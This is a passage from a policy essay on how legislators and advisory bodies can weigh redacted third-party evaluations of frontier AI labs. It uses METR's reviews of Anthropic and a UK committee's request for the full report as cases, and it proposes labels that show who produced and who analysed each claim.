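METR had contradicted Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample. That record is a better reason to trust METR's judgement than Anthropic's own standard for evaluators. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet an evaluator who works in the company's offices depends on it for access, and METR discloses on its home page that several developers give it access and free model use.

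### Who should see the redacted evidence?

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head in Britain and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December and pointed out that a reason for not publishing information is not a reason for keeping it from a committee.

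He is right about the distinction, but a leak would still help Anthropic's rivals, and a parliamentary committee can't protect secrets as well as a secure laboratory can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A US committee can enforce a subpoena much more effectively than a Commons committee can enforce a request to an American company.

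Legislators who obtained the full report would still have no one to interpret the internal training data in it. A second team of evaluators could help more by reading the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publishing whether it reached the same conclusions. The Health Effects Institute did this for Harvard's confidential data on air pollution. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It could also agree to publish the redacted passages after a fixed period, once they were too old to help competitors.

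### Labelling who produced a claim

METR's reviews give an advisory body a good starting point for labelling evidence. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence under separate headings. The non-public evidence included five passages missing from the published report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, apart from what the text notes, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can compare this with the November statement and see at once which document requires more trust.

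These notes describe whole documents, but an aide usually quotes a single sentence, so an advisory body could label each important claim with who produced the evidence and who analysed it.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Developer's own statement | Anthropic's August estimate that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research |
| Developer's data, analysed by outsiders | METR's finding that index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast |
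| Outside test, by the developer's permission | The AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models |
| Outside test that others can repeat | An academic test of a released model, with the questions published |
| Developer's answer to a legal demand | A reply to the EU AI Office's questions |

Claims with the last label are more reliable than a press release, because a company that lies to a regulator risks a penalty, but they still need care because the company wrote them. The labels identify the source of each claim and do not rank the claims, since a careful developer's account of its own model may be more accurate than a hurried outside test.

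Any claim based on private access should also state whether the developer could remove text and whether the conclusion depends on anything it removed. For METR's main finding, a full label might read: "METR made this estimate from Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic could redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative." This would fit in a footnote to a bill summary, and a judge could raise the same points with an expert who relied on the estimate.

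A claim should also keep its label when somebody repeats it. Cotra, Mowshowitz and Brinsa all discuss METR's main finding, and without the label an aide could count that finding more than once. The same could happen with the claims that the UN panel took from the *International AI Safety Report*.
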